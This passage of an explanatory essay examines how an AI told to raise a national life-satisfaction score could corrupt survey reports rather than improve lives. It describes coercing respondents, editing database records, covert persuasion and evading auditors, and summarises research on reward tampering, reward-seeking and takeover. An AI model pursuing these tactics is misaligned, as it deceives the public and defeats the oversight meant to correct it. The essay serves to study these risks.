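Early on, people give up a little control for a lot of comfort, and both the score and their total wellbeing rise. Past the midpoint, they lose more from giving up control than they gain from added comfort, so their total wellbeing falls while the score keeps rising. By the time the AI reaches a perfect score, people are worse off than when it started.

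Misweighting does less harm in this model. If the score counted comfort twice as heavily as control, the AI would stop at 8.9 for comfort and 4.5 for control, for a total only about 5% below the best possible. But small weighting errors can do more harm in other cases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an objective that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. The AI does best by collecting that reward indefinitely and never reaches the goal. An AI whose score gave a little credit for savings might similarly keep people saving for retirement and never let them retire.

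In the table, the damage stops at 10 because control cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the total can eventually fall below any given level under several assumptions. People must want more of every good, and resources must be limited, so that more of one good eventually means less of another. Pushing any good far enough must stop being worth the resources it takes, for example because each extra unit adds less value. At least one omitted good must be able to fall very low. The result also assumes that the AI pushes its score as high as it can go.

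Answers to a life satisfaction question leave out whatever people don't know about or don't think of, even though people can take anything they like into account. A man whose neighbours have quietly stopped trusting him may still answer 9. Young children and future generations do not answer at all. An ordinary government has no particular reason to sacrifice what the answers leave out, but an optimizer will do so whenever it raises the score.

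### A scale that ends at 10

Survey scales also have a maximum. In a country with an average of 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, the score can rise by only 3.3 points, however much life improves. If everyone reached 10, the measure could no longer distinguish good lives from better ones. A cure for migraine would not raise the score, so the AI would have no reason to look for one. It would also have no reason to protect anything people could lose while still answering 10.

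Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar fault in instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. They call this an extremal effect because the relationship between the reading and the wind changes beyond a threshold. On a survey scale, people reach the threshold one at a time, long before the national average reaches 10. Someone who answers 9 can add only one point, while someone who answers 3 can add seven. This could be an advantage because it gives the AI more to gain from helping dissatisfied people, provided that raising a score by one point takes about the same resources for everyone.

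Limiting the score also gives some protection against freak scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome in their model, because no action can earn a million points. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the error, which is the gap between the score and the true goal (here, wellbeing), can be huge even when the score is not, because the true goal can fall very low. If terrified people all answered 10, the score would stay within its limits, but the error would be larger the more miserable they were.

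### How hard can an AI safely optimize?

The link between score and wellbeing is most likely to hold when selection is mild, the error has thin tails, and the score omits nothing important that the optimizer could sacrifice to raise it. A ministry that compares five ordinary programmes by their effect on life satisfaction nearly meets these conditions. In the bell-curve example, the best-scoring of five policies has an expected wellbeing (W) of about 0.8, which is better than choosing at random, and five familiar programmes are unlikely to include one with an extreme error in its score.

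The same objective becomes more dangerous when a more capable AI pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an AI that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes, such as a survey average. The paper assumes that the present state of the world is much better than most of the states a very capable AI could bring about. Under these conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, an AI with the right amount of capability produces valuable results, and an extremely capable one tends towards catastrophe. Improving the objective enough to avoid catastrophe would require an impractical amount of information about what people want.

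*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot find the point where optimization turns harmful before they reach it. They would need to know how the error behaves at the extremes, which would require an exact description of the true goal, and nobody can write one. The paper concludes that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, and that developers should set a limit in advance, for instance by stopping training early.

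Their claim about the default goes further than the mathematics, because the theorems cover particular distributions, and not knowing whether an error has heavy tails is different from knowing that it does. The case for a limit does not depend on that claim. A government that cannot tell whether it is in the first or second column of the heavy-tail table gives up some possible gains by stopping at a score of 3, but avoids the risk of ending up with almost nothing at 20.

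More recent work suggests that developers can estimate part of the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, with a much larger model standing in for the human judges. The gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the amount of optimization, whichever was smaller:

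gain ∝ √min(log(comparisons), optimization)

The amount of optimization here is how far the system moves from its original behavior. By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, and optimizing beyond what the data support risks making things worse. The formula fit the results closely, and the system's behavior was much like selecting among draws from a bell curve using noisy feedback, which is the benign case.

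The formula deals with errors from having too little data about the judges' preferences, which were by definition the true goal in the experiment. In a wellbeing survey, the answers are a stand-in for wellbeing, so a million more of them would help an AI predict what people will say but would not correct for anything people misjudge or leave out.

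## Why would an AI find it cheaper to corrupt reports than to improve lives?

The errors discussed so far were already in the measure, and an optimizer only had to pick the policies whose scores they inflated. An AI that deals with people directly can also create errors, by changing how people answer or what happens to their answers afterwards. If this takes fewer resources than improving people's lives, an AI that looks for the least resource-intensive way to reach its target will do a lot of it.

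### From a life to a statistic

Suppose that Rosa, who lives in the country from the opening case, rents a damp flat. Six links connect the flat with the national average:

1. Circumstances: the flat is damp and gives Rosa a cough.
2. Experience: she sleeps badly and feels tired and low for much of the day.
3. Judgement: when she thinks about her life as a whole, she considers it mediocre.
4. Answer: she tells an interviewer that her life satisfaction is 5.
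5. Record: the interviewer enters a 5 in the statistics office's database.
6. Published average: the office combines Rosa's 5 with the other answers and publishes 6.0.

Each link depends mainly on the one before it, so repairing the flat could change all six. Effects rarely run the other way. For example, changing the 5 in the database to an 8 would not make Rosa's flat any less damp.

| Where the change starts | What the AI might do | What stays the same |
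|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Repair the flat | Nothing has to |
| Experience | Give Rosa a drug that lifts her mood | The flat |
| Judgement | Show her stories about people in worse housing | The flat and how she feels during the day |
| Answer | Tell her that low scores will cost her district money | The flat, her feelings and her opinion of her life |
| Record | Change the 5 to an 8 | All of these, and what she told the interviewer |
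| Published average | Give less weight to districts with bad housing | All of these, and the stored answers |

A change that starts after the first link is not always corruption. A good cough medicine would leave the flat damp, but Rosa would be better off because she would sleep better. The last three rows are clearer cases of corruption, because the score rises while Rosa's life, her feelings and her opinion of her life stay the same. An AI might not need real respondents, since the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that AI-generated responses can pass as human in online surveys.

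*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to work out what an AI has reason to influence. In the paper's terms, causing an event is an instrumental goal for an AI if the AI can do it and would earn more reward as a result. Such an event must lie on a causal path from the AI's actions to its reward. If the reward is the published average, all six links can lie on such a path.

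A diagram of this kind can rule out some actions, although it cannot show that the AI will act on a particular link. For example, if the AI can neither open the database nor persuade a clerk to open it, rewriting Rosa's record cannot be one of its instrumental goals. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish changing the rule that turns information into reward from changing the information itself. If an office keeps its survey weights out of the AI's reach, it protects the rule, but the AI can still influence what Rosa says.

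### Why the later links cost less

One reason is that a survey samples far fewer people than it represents. Suppose 1,000 respondents stand for a country of ten million, and the AI has to raise average life satisfaction by two points. If it doesn't know who will take part, it has to improve almost everyone's life, for a total gain of 20 million points. Corrupting the reports means adding only 2,000 points across 1,000 answers, which takes a single command in the database. If the AI learned the respondents' names in advance, it could also reach its target by improving those 1,000 lives and ignoring the other 9,999,000.

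Keeping survey respondents' names secret helps, but corrupting their answers still costs less than improving their lives. A message that changes what people think a 10 on the survey requires costs little more to send to ten million phones than to 1,000, while repairing ten million homes costs about 10,000 times as much as repairing 1,000.

Survey research allows a rough comparison of costs. When Gallup asked Americans about politics first, their average ladder score was about 0.6 of a step lower. In the West German study, a rise of about 15 percentage points in regional unemployment went with a similar loss of life satisfaction among private-sector employees. The comparison is loose because the questions and countries were different, but reordering a questionnaire costs almost nothing, whereas reducing unemployment by that much takes years and a great deal of money.

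The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given a more general reason, in an earlier passage that Carl Shulman quotes in the discussion under Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano imagines an AI whose task is to make its sensors show good things happening. There are "many fewer constraints" on what reaches the sensors than on what the world is like, so the AI can produce better-looking results more easily by controlling the sensors. In a wellbeing survey, the sensor reading is a whole number from 0 to 10. Getting one digit in the database changed to an 8 is easier than dealing with Rosa's landlord, her lungs and her bank balance so that her life is worth an 8.

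Survey answers can be hard to influence. Researchers who tried to change people's moods just before asking about life satisfaction mostly found small and inconsistent effects. But even if people are generally hard to manipulate, the argument holds as long as some way of changing their answers takes fewer resources per point than the next real improvement.

### The cheapest way to gain two points

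A simple model with invented numbers shows how much difference the costs make. Suppose that raising the average by *a* points by improving lives costs 100a², and raising it by *m* points by influencing answers costs 10m². The AI has to reach the government's target, a + m = 2, at the lowest total cost. The costs are squared because the AI uses the easiest opportunities first, so each further point costs more than the one before.

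The AI should keep shifting effort to whichever route has the cheaper next step, until the next step costs the same on both. The next step costs 200a per point for real improvement and 20m for influence, so the cheapest mix has m = 10a. Since the two must add up to 2:

- a = 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.18
- m = 20 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.82
- total cost = 100 × 0.18² + 10 × 1.82² ≈ 36

Reaching the target through real improvement alone would cost 100 × 2² = 400. The AI reaches the government's target of 8 for 36, less than a tenth of that cost, but more than 90% of the rise comes from influencing reports. Spending the same 36 only on people's lives would have improved them by 0.6 points, more than three times their real gain.

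If influence became ten times cheaper, at a cost of m², it would account for 1.98 points of the 2-point rise, and the total cost would fall to about 4. A more capable AI might also find cheaper ways to improve lives, such as by discovering new treatments. If both costs fell by the same factor, the mix wouldn't change. Even if the cost of real improvement fell to 10a², matching the original 10m² for influence, the AI would still get one of its two points from influence.

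The government could try to make influence expensive by charging the AI a penalty of *k* for each point of it.

| Penalty per point (k) | Real improvement (a) | Influence (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The AI stops using influence only when the penalty reaches 400, the marginal cost of the last real point (200 × 2). With a smaller penalty, it can save money by replacing the most expensive real improvements with a little influence. Making influence ten times cheaper doesn't change this threshold, because in this model the first small amount of influence already costs almost nothing. The threshold does rise with the target, so a target of half a point would need a penalty of only 100.

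These figures hold only if the government detects all the influence. If it detects one tenth, the penalty has to be 4,000 per detected point to have the same effect on average. The AI would also have a reason to switch to the kinds of influence the government is worst at detecting.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in human jobs. If a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for those draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed salary, with no bonus even for measurable work.

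Their result applies to the AI because a point of influence raises the survey average exactly as much as a point of real improvement. If the government replaced the fixed target with a reward of *r* for every point, the AI would choose a = r ÷ 200 points of real improvement and m = r ÷ 20 points of influence. Halving the reward would halve both, so influence would still account for ten elevenths of the rise. A teacher on a fixed salary may teach well out of professional pride or affection for the children, but an AI that chooses its actions only by their effect on the score has no comparable motive.

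### When real improvements are cheap

Some real improvements cost very little, such as fixing a confusing benefits form or telephoning lonely patients. Suppose such measures provide the first half-point for free, and raising real improvement, a, beyond that costs 100(a − 0.5)². The cheapest way to gain two points then combines about 0.64 points of real improvement with 1.36 of influence. The real improvement is more than three times as large as before, but influence still accounts for about two thirds of the rise.

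If the government had asked for a rise of half a point, the AI could have reached it through cheap improvements, without influencing anyone's reports. The AI runs out of cheap improvements long before it reaches 8 out of 10, so they are more reassuring to a government that wants gradual progress than to one that wants an 8.

### What an AI can learn from a corrupted score

In the cost model, the AI can tell which points are real, but a learning AI may have to infer this from the score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an AI that sees only an observed reward, which in some situations differs from the true reward. In one example, a cleaning robot gets into the shower, where the water shorts out the sensor that reports its reward, and from then on it observes the highest possible reward. Its true reward there is low because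 the house isn't getting any cleaner.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no learning method can be relied on if any kind of corruption is possible. For every world the AI might be in, there is another in which it observes exactly the same rewards but good and bad are swapped. Suppose the true reward for each day is between 0 and 1. If the AI's behavior earns a total true reward of 90 over 100 days in one world, the same behavior earns 10 in the other, and the AI cannot tell from its observations which world it is in.

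In the survey, a campaign might have made people more satisfied in one world and miserable but afraid to say so in the other. The theorem measures an AI's performance by its regret, which is the true reward it loses by not knowing the truth from the start. In the worst case, any method's regret is at least half that of the worst possible method.

The researchers acknowledge that this isn't surprising, because if anything can be corrupt, the observed reward carries no information. Their second result is more troubling because it holds even when the AI can never get stuck, most options are good and very few are corrupt. Suppose the AI has 100 policies to choose from, with true values from 0.01 to 1, and every score is correct except that those of the best and worst policies are swapped. The AI settles on the worst policy and loses 0.99 a day, almost the most it could lose.

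An AI that tries to maximize the true reward, and treats the observed reward only as evidence, can do just as badly if it has no other information, because it can't find out which two scores are wrong. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict that an ordinary wellbeing programme would go this badly.

But a capable AI would have information besides its reward, and many people would expect it to know what the government meant. The AI in the proof learns about each situation only from the reward it receives there, just as the robot learns about the shower by standing in it. Everitt and colleagues found that an AI can do much better if it can also learn about a situation from other sources, such as stories. If at most two sources are corrupt, most of any five must be right. An AI that has learned from millions of books and conversations has plenty of evidence that people don't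 want to be frightened into giving high answers.

An AI can know what someone meant without aiming at it. The officials in Jiangsu surely understood that the province wanted to know how people were living, and they coached residents anyway because the province judged them by the answers. If an AI chooses actions by their predicted effect on the survey average, knowing what the government meant will improve its predictions but won't change its goal. It could use the same knowledge to predict which kinds of influence an auditor would object to.

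### An AI that tests where its reward comes from

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would corrupt its reward even if the measure were perfect. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he imagines a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the AI as a reward.

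Two hypotheses fit everything the AI has observed. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The AI can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the AI rejects the hypothesis about the box. From then on, it can get the most reward by controlling what the camera records, and the state of the world matters to it only as a means to that.

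In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe the underlying difficulty as separating a message from what it refers to. When people send a high reward because something in the world satisfied them, the AI may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview:

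1. The AI forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests its hypotheses when the answer is worth knowing.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the AI would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A much more capable agent will probably beat a less capable one in a contest if winning is possible, so people would probably fail to stop it.

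Some of these assumptions fail for some systems. A chess program probably violates the third, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about computers on planet Earth. An AI that optimizes only its next few rewards violates the fourth, because a test would take up too much of that period. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second. But an AI that manages a national wellbeing programme has to understand surveys, databases and interviewers to do its job, so the hypothesis that its reward comes from a file in the statistics office would not be far-fetched. It would also act over many years, so a small test would take up little of its time.

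The last two assumptions lead Cohen to his most extreme conclusion, that the AI would try to take over the world and devote its resources to protecting its reward, because anything less would leave a risk that people would switch it off. He doubts that a less powerful AI would tamper at all, since people would shut it down as soon as it did anything that looked bad.

Tampering is easier to recognize with a camera than with a survey. A sheet of paper in front of a camera looks like tampering, but a new question order or a public campaign about gratitude looks like ordinary government business. An AI could use such changes to raise reported happiness by a point or more without controlling anything else, so the risk to wellbeing measures doesn't depend on whether a takeover is possible.

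The podcast's hosts asked why nobody could simply tell the AI to make the world better. Cohen replied that he knew of no convincing way to turn that instruction into a program that acts on it, though he didn't think it impossible. Language models have since reduced this problem, because they often follow written instructions. But if their developers also train them on a score, training will favour whatever raises the score, including behaviour that breaks the instructions if nobody catches it.

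### Would a trained AI pursue its reward at all?

Another AI researcher, Alex Turner, argues that an AI trained with rewards will not necessarily want rewards. Developers use reward to shape the AI, but the AI need not care about it or even represent it. One of the podcast's hosts compared this to dog breeding. Someone who always breeds from the dog that performs a task best will end up with dogs that are good at the task, but none of the dogs needs to know that anyone was selecting them. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people pursue other things.

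Cohen answers that evolution is slow and has to wait for real events, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. An AI's training can include imagined situations, so it can remove such gaps faster. He also argues that an AI facing an unfamiliar task has to learn what counts as success from something it observes, as a player of a new video game learns from the score. The AI can interfere with that observation, whatever it is.

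Turner's objection is a good reply to the claim that reward training must produce an AI that tries to seize its reward. It is less reassuring in the opening case, because the designers built that AI to plan its actions to raise the survey average.

Training can also produce manipulation in an AI that doesn't pursue reward. Suppose an AI sends people a thousand versions of a weekly message, and one version happens to make them compare themselves with poorer neighbours. Those people rate their happiness higher, so training makes messages of that kind more common, even if the AI has no plan and no idea what a reward is. If better lives and higher ratings went together in most of its training, the AI might instead learn to pursue better lives, but the reward alone wouldn't ensure this.

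Recent evidence suggests that training can make a model more responsive to information about what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders (the systems that score a model's work) reward one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Later versions showed a stronger tendency to write code in the style that graders supposedly reward. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed less.

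The researchers then used the same procedure to test honesty. In one test, a model had to promise its supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in a late version than in an early one. An AI like this might report survey results honestly only while it believed that graders rewarded honesty.

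These results weaken Turner's objection but don't settle the question. The experiments measure how a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a post about the same research, they can't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. The difference would matter little to Rosa, because an AI that pursued high survey answers for any of these reasons could gain by influencing what she says.

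### Getting what people measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes how a whole society could go wrong in this way without any single AI seizing its reward. He contrasts easily measured goals with the harder goals behind them, such as improving someone's reported life satisfaction and actually helping them live a good life. People can pursue an easily measured goal by trial and error, because they quickly see what works. Finding out whether a change made someone's life better takes understanding as well as data. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue each kind of goal, because it can try a huge number of strategies for improving anything that can be measured.

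Christiano expects the measures to track what people want for a while and then stop doing so. For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and increase people's sense of security might at first reduce crime. Later it would get better measured results by hiding its failures, discouraging complaints and giving people a false sense of security. At first, citizens and officials would correct such problems by improving the measures and banning particular abuses. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to correct without AI, and they would have to judge the AI's corrections by some other easily measured result.

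There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, because people would be getting richer for some time and some of the rise in a wellbeing index would be real. In the cost model, the AI improves lives by 0.18 points, and a minister could show journalists the repaired flats.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why a society would fail to stop this in time. A government or company that stopped using the AI might fall behind its rivals. People who profited from the measures would lobby against reform, and others would be unsure whether things were getting worse. Society might also come to depend on the systems, which could resist correction. A wellbeing index would create most of the same pressures. A government that had promised a score of 8 and published 7.9 would have little reason to pay for an investigation that might lower the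 score to 6.2.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Christiano doubts that crude tampering is the most likely failure. Shulman asked him why an AI in his scenario wouldn't take control of the cameras that people used to judge its work. Christiano replied that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors have intermediate stages with "hints of corruption". A weaker AI could recognize these, and the tampering AI would then receive a low reward. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but "quite late", and thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

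The record so far partly supports him. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been harmless, and that developers could usually fix the objective. They warn of catastrophe from much more capable systems with an objective that nobody can revise. Shulman was more optimistic than Christiano about partial failures because he thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo manipulation such as social media feeds that maximize clicks. But he thought people who had lost the power to do this would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

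Catching tampering also depends on who can explain what happened. Clarke points out that people who tamper with measurements in human institutions tend to get caught, as happened with CompStat, the New York police department's system for managing by crime statistics. He thought AI systems might be harder to investigate. In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah replied that researchers can inspect an AI more easily than a human brain. Another commenter answered that it is still easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, partly because the editor can answer questions.

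If the AI keeps optimizing the same score, catching its early attempts pushes it toward methods that people don't notice. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagines an AI that reduces recorded crime by making the report forms longer. People soon notice and forbid this, and the AI goes through many such corrections before it finds a method that nobody notices. Suppose an AI could raise life satisfaction scores in 100 ways that don't improve lives, and auditors can recognize 95 of them. Forbidding those 95 prevents a lot of harm, but any remaining manipulation will be of the five kinds that auditors can't recognize.

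Christiano's reply is most convincing for the record and the published average, where tampering leaves traces. Someone has to open a file or change a formula, and an auditor can compare the stored answers with recordings of the interviews. Slow changes in people's standards are much harder to catch. If Rosa gradually comes to think that a damp flat is compatible with an 8, she tells the interviewer 8, and the recording matches the database. People's standards also change without an AI, so an auditor who noticed the change would still have to show what caused it.

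## If people sincerely report more satisfaction, can the measure still have been corrupted?

A recording of Rosa's interview doesn't reveal why she said 8 when she used to say 5. Suppose the AI has run a campaign in her district and her flat is as damp as ever. Her new answer could have any of three explanations:

- She is lying. The AI has warned residents that low scores will cost the district money, so she says 8 although she still thinks her life is mediocre.
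- She has rescaled. The AI has published a guide to the survey that describes an 8 as an ordinary life with its share of troubles. Rosa still thinks her life is mediocre, but 8 is now her number for a mediocre life.
- Her standards have fallen. She used to think a good life included a dry home and a full night's sleep. After months of stories about people in worse housing, she thinks a roof and friendly neighbours are enough, and she honestly believes her life is going well.

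If Rosa is lying, her wellbeing hasn't risen, and the threat may have made her more anxious. If she has rescaled her answers, as people also seem to do in ordinary surveys, that doesn't benefit her either. In both cases the AI has corrupted the report. If her standards have fallen, her answer is accurate, because she is as satisfied as she says. Whether the AI has corrupted the measure then depends on whether her wellbeing rose, and philosophers disagree about that.

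It is hard to tell rescaling from lowered standards. If an interviewer asked Rosa to rate her life as it was before the campaign, she would give it an 8 in either case. Asking her to describe her life in words might work better, because she would call it mediocre if she had only rescaled and good if her standards had fallen.

### Is being satisfied the same as doing well?

On the life satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Wayne Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). The theory is attractive because it makes people the authorities on their own lives. According to this theory, a gloomy person who thinks her work is worth the gloom can be doing well, whereas a hedonist would have to count the gloom as lowering her wellbeing.

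Plant (2025) argues in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that the life satisfaction theory of wellbeing is a desire theory that counts only people's desires about their lives as a whole. To judge how her life is going, Rosa, who lives in a damp flat, has to compare it with how she wants it to go. If Plant is right, the theory implies that she can become better off either by getting a dry flat or by ceasing to want one.

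Plant's main objection to the theory is that it makes wellbeing whimsical. He imagines someone who decides one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which he has done, and concludes that his life could not be going better. The next day he decides that all that matters is being King of England, and concludes that it could not be going worse. The argument runs as follows:

1. On the life satisfaction theory, how well a person's life is going depends entirely on that person's judgement of it.
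2. People can judge their lives by any standard they like, and can change the standard at any time.
3. A person's wellbeing could therefore go from the lowest level to the highest without any other change in their life.
4. That is absurd, so the theory is false.

If the theory were true, Rosa would not need a better flat to have the best possible life. Plant writes that you could "simply change how you think about your life". Hedonism doesn't have this consequence, because although practising gratitude can make people happier, nobody reaches the greatest possible happiness just by deciding to.

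A defender of the theory might reply that people don't change their standards so freely. Plant answers that a theory of wellbeing has to be right about imaginary cases too. He adds that if the theory were true, people ought to change their standards, since doing so would be an easy way to become better off.

Another reply is to limit how people may reason, for example by forbidding contradictions and false beliefs. But someone could obey both rules and still decide that his life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. To rule this out, the defender would have to say which reasons are good, and then people would no longer be the authorities on their own wellbeing.

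The best reply is that the judgement has to be sincere, and people can't make themselves believe that their lives are perfect. Plant responds with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't stop believing that his actions are wrong, although he would like to. If his wellbeing depends on his deep beliefs, his life is going badly and he can't change that. If it depends on his considered view instead, he can once again change his wellbeing at will by changing how he judges his life.

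Requiring sincerity seems to block the overnight conversions in Plant's examples, since few people could convert themselves by trying. But it doesn't help when someone else changes people's standards. Rosa could not have decided to be content with a damp flat, but a long campaign might make her content, and she would sincerely believe she was. Plant's objection is therefore stronger against a survey average that an AI is trying to raise than against the same average when no AI is trying to raise it.

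Plant also objects that infants and most animals can't judge their lives as a whole, so on this theory nothing could be good or bad for them, even being set on fire. He still expects life satisfaction scores to contain important information about wellbeing, and suggests using the surveys while researchers look for something better.

### Contentment under deprivation

In a fable by Aesop, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, a preference that has adjusted to what is available. In the book's title chapter, he uses it against utilitarians who judge policies by how far they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he no longer wants them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

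The philosopher Richard Holton argues in a preface to Elster's book that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. If tenants always came to terms with damp, for example, their scores would eventually be the same with or without repairs.

In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a man who has adapted in this way to his whole life. He is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made him satisfied with his lot. Sen agrees that happiness is valuable but thinks other things are too. He also points out that a person can be satisfied without something and still value it. If Rosa says 8 but would still much rather have a dry flat, her answer doesn't show that she lacks something she values.

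In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, a paper on women's position in households, Sen (1987) explains why deprived people may not complain. They may not know that things could be different, and wanting less protects them from disappointment. He adds that "acute inequalities often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived". Health surveys in India seem to show a similar pattern. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates show that the poor are less healthy. Poorer people may accept as normal what richer people call an illness, but they may also see doctors less often and so have fewer diagnoses to report.

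Elster would want to know how Rosa came to be content. For Sen, her cough and broken sleep make her life worse even if she became content after years of careful thought. But Sen's view requires somebody to decide what counts as deprivation, and Rosa may disagree with them. Letting someone else decide is easier to accept for illness and hunger than for, say, living alone.

### Sumner's two conditions

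Sumner tried to account for people who are satisfied despite deprivation without overruling their judgment. He holds that satisfaction counts as wellbeing only if it is authentic, meaning that the person is informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008), a critical study of the theory, quotes his suspicion that the standards of the satisfied poor "have been artificially lowered or distorted by processes of indoctrination or exploitation". In his view, their values may not be mistaken, but they never had a chance to form values of their own.

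The requirement that people be informed is meant for cases like a businessman who dies satisfied with his life, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, his children were using him and his partner was stealing from the firm. Petersen finds two versions of this requirement in Sumner. In the first, the person's satisfaction must not rest on false beliefs. In the second, no new information would change their judgement. In both versions, only information about "sectors of her life which clearly matter to her" counts.

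Petersen thinks Sumner's requirement goes too far. He imagines a man who holds a toy gun to your head, counts to ten and walks away. You were terrified because you believed the gun was real, so on Sumner's theory your terror would not count as a loss of wellbeing at the time, which is hard to accept. This is a good objection to applying the requirement to feelings, but a weaker objection to applying it to judgements about a whole life, which life satisfaction surveys record.

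Petersen also points out that informed judgements can conflict. At 50, Rosa might learn how the campaign worked and decide that her contented years were a sham. At 70, with the same information but different values, she might decide that they were good years. Sumner's theory doesn't determine which judgement is correct. An AI still influencing Rosa at 70 could also influence her judgement of what it had done to her at 40.

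### Persuasion by true statements

An AI can change Rosa's standards without lying. Suppose it truthfully tells her that some families share a single room and that most people in her grandparents' time had no heating, but never mentions that the city pays for damp repairs or that damp can make a cough worse. Her answer rises from 5 to 8.

Rosa may well count as informed under the version of Sumner's requirement that rules out false beliefs. She has learned several facts and believes nothing untrue, even though she hasn't thought about repairs. The AI would fail this test only if its selection of facts led her to a false conclusion, such as that nobody could do anything about the damp.

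The stricter version, which requires that no new information would change her judgement, works better. If hearing about the repair grant would bring her answer back down to 5, she was not properly informed. But almost nobody can be sure of passing this test, since there is always more to learn. The order in which she hears the facts may also matter, and another batch of true stories might raise her answer from 5 back to 8.

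The AI could also get around the stricter version. Sumner requires information only about the parts of life that matter to the person, and the campaign changes what matters to her. The less Rosa cares about housing, the less news of the grant would affect her answer, and once it wouldn't affect her answer at all, she counts as informed on both versions.

That leaves the requirement that she be autonomous. Sumner doesn't fully work out what this involves, and a series of true stories isn't obviously coercion or indoctrination. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, offers a more exact test. He calls an influence covert if it could not explain a person's commitment once the person knew about it. In one of his examples, a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. Viewers think they want ice cream because it is delicious. If they learn about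 the trick, they either find their own reasons for wanting it or reject the craving.

Applying the test to Rosa would mean telling her that an AI chose the stories because they raise survey scores, and that it left out the repair grant. If she then thinks a roof and friendly neighbours are not enough, the influence was covert. A government could run the same test on a whole district. Suppose the campaign raises average life satisfaction from 6.0 to 6.8, and a random half of residents then learn how it worked and what it left out. If their average falls to 6.2, about three quarters of the rise depended on people not knowing. This would be a rough estimate, because some of the fall might come from anger at the manipulation.

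Passing the test would not prove that Rosa was autonomous. Colburn presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient. The religious and political pressure that Sen worried about is often open, and people who know what their community wants them to believe may believe it anyway.

### What each theory implies about Rosa

The table shows whether Rosa is better off after her answer rises from 5 to 8 in the same damp flat.

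| What changed | Hedonism | Simple life satisfaction theory | Sumner's theory | Objective list that includes health and pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lies | No | No | No | No |
| She rescales | No | No | No | No |
| Her standards fall, but her days feel the same | Hardly | Yes | Only if she is informed and autonomous | Hardly |
| Her standards fall and her days feel better | Yes | Yes | Only if she is informed and autonomous | Yes, but her health is no better |

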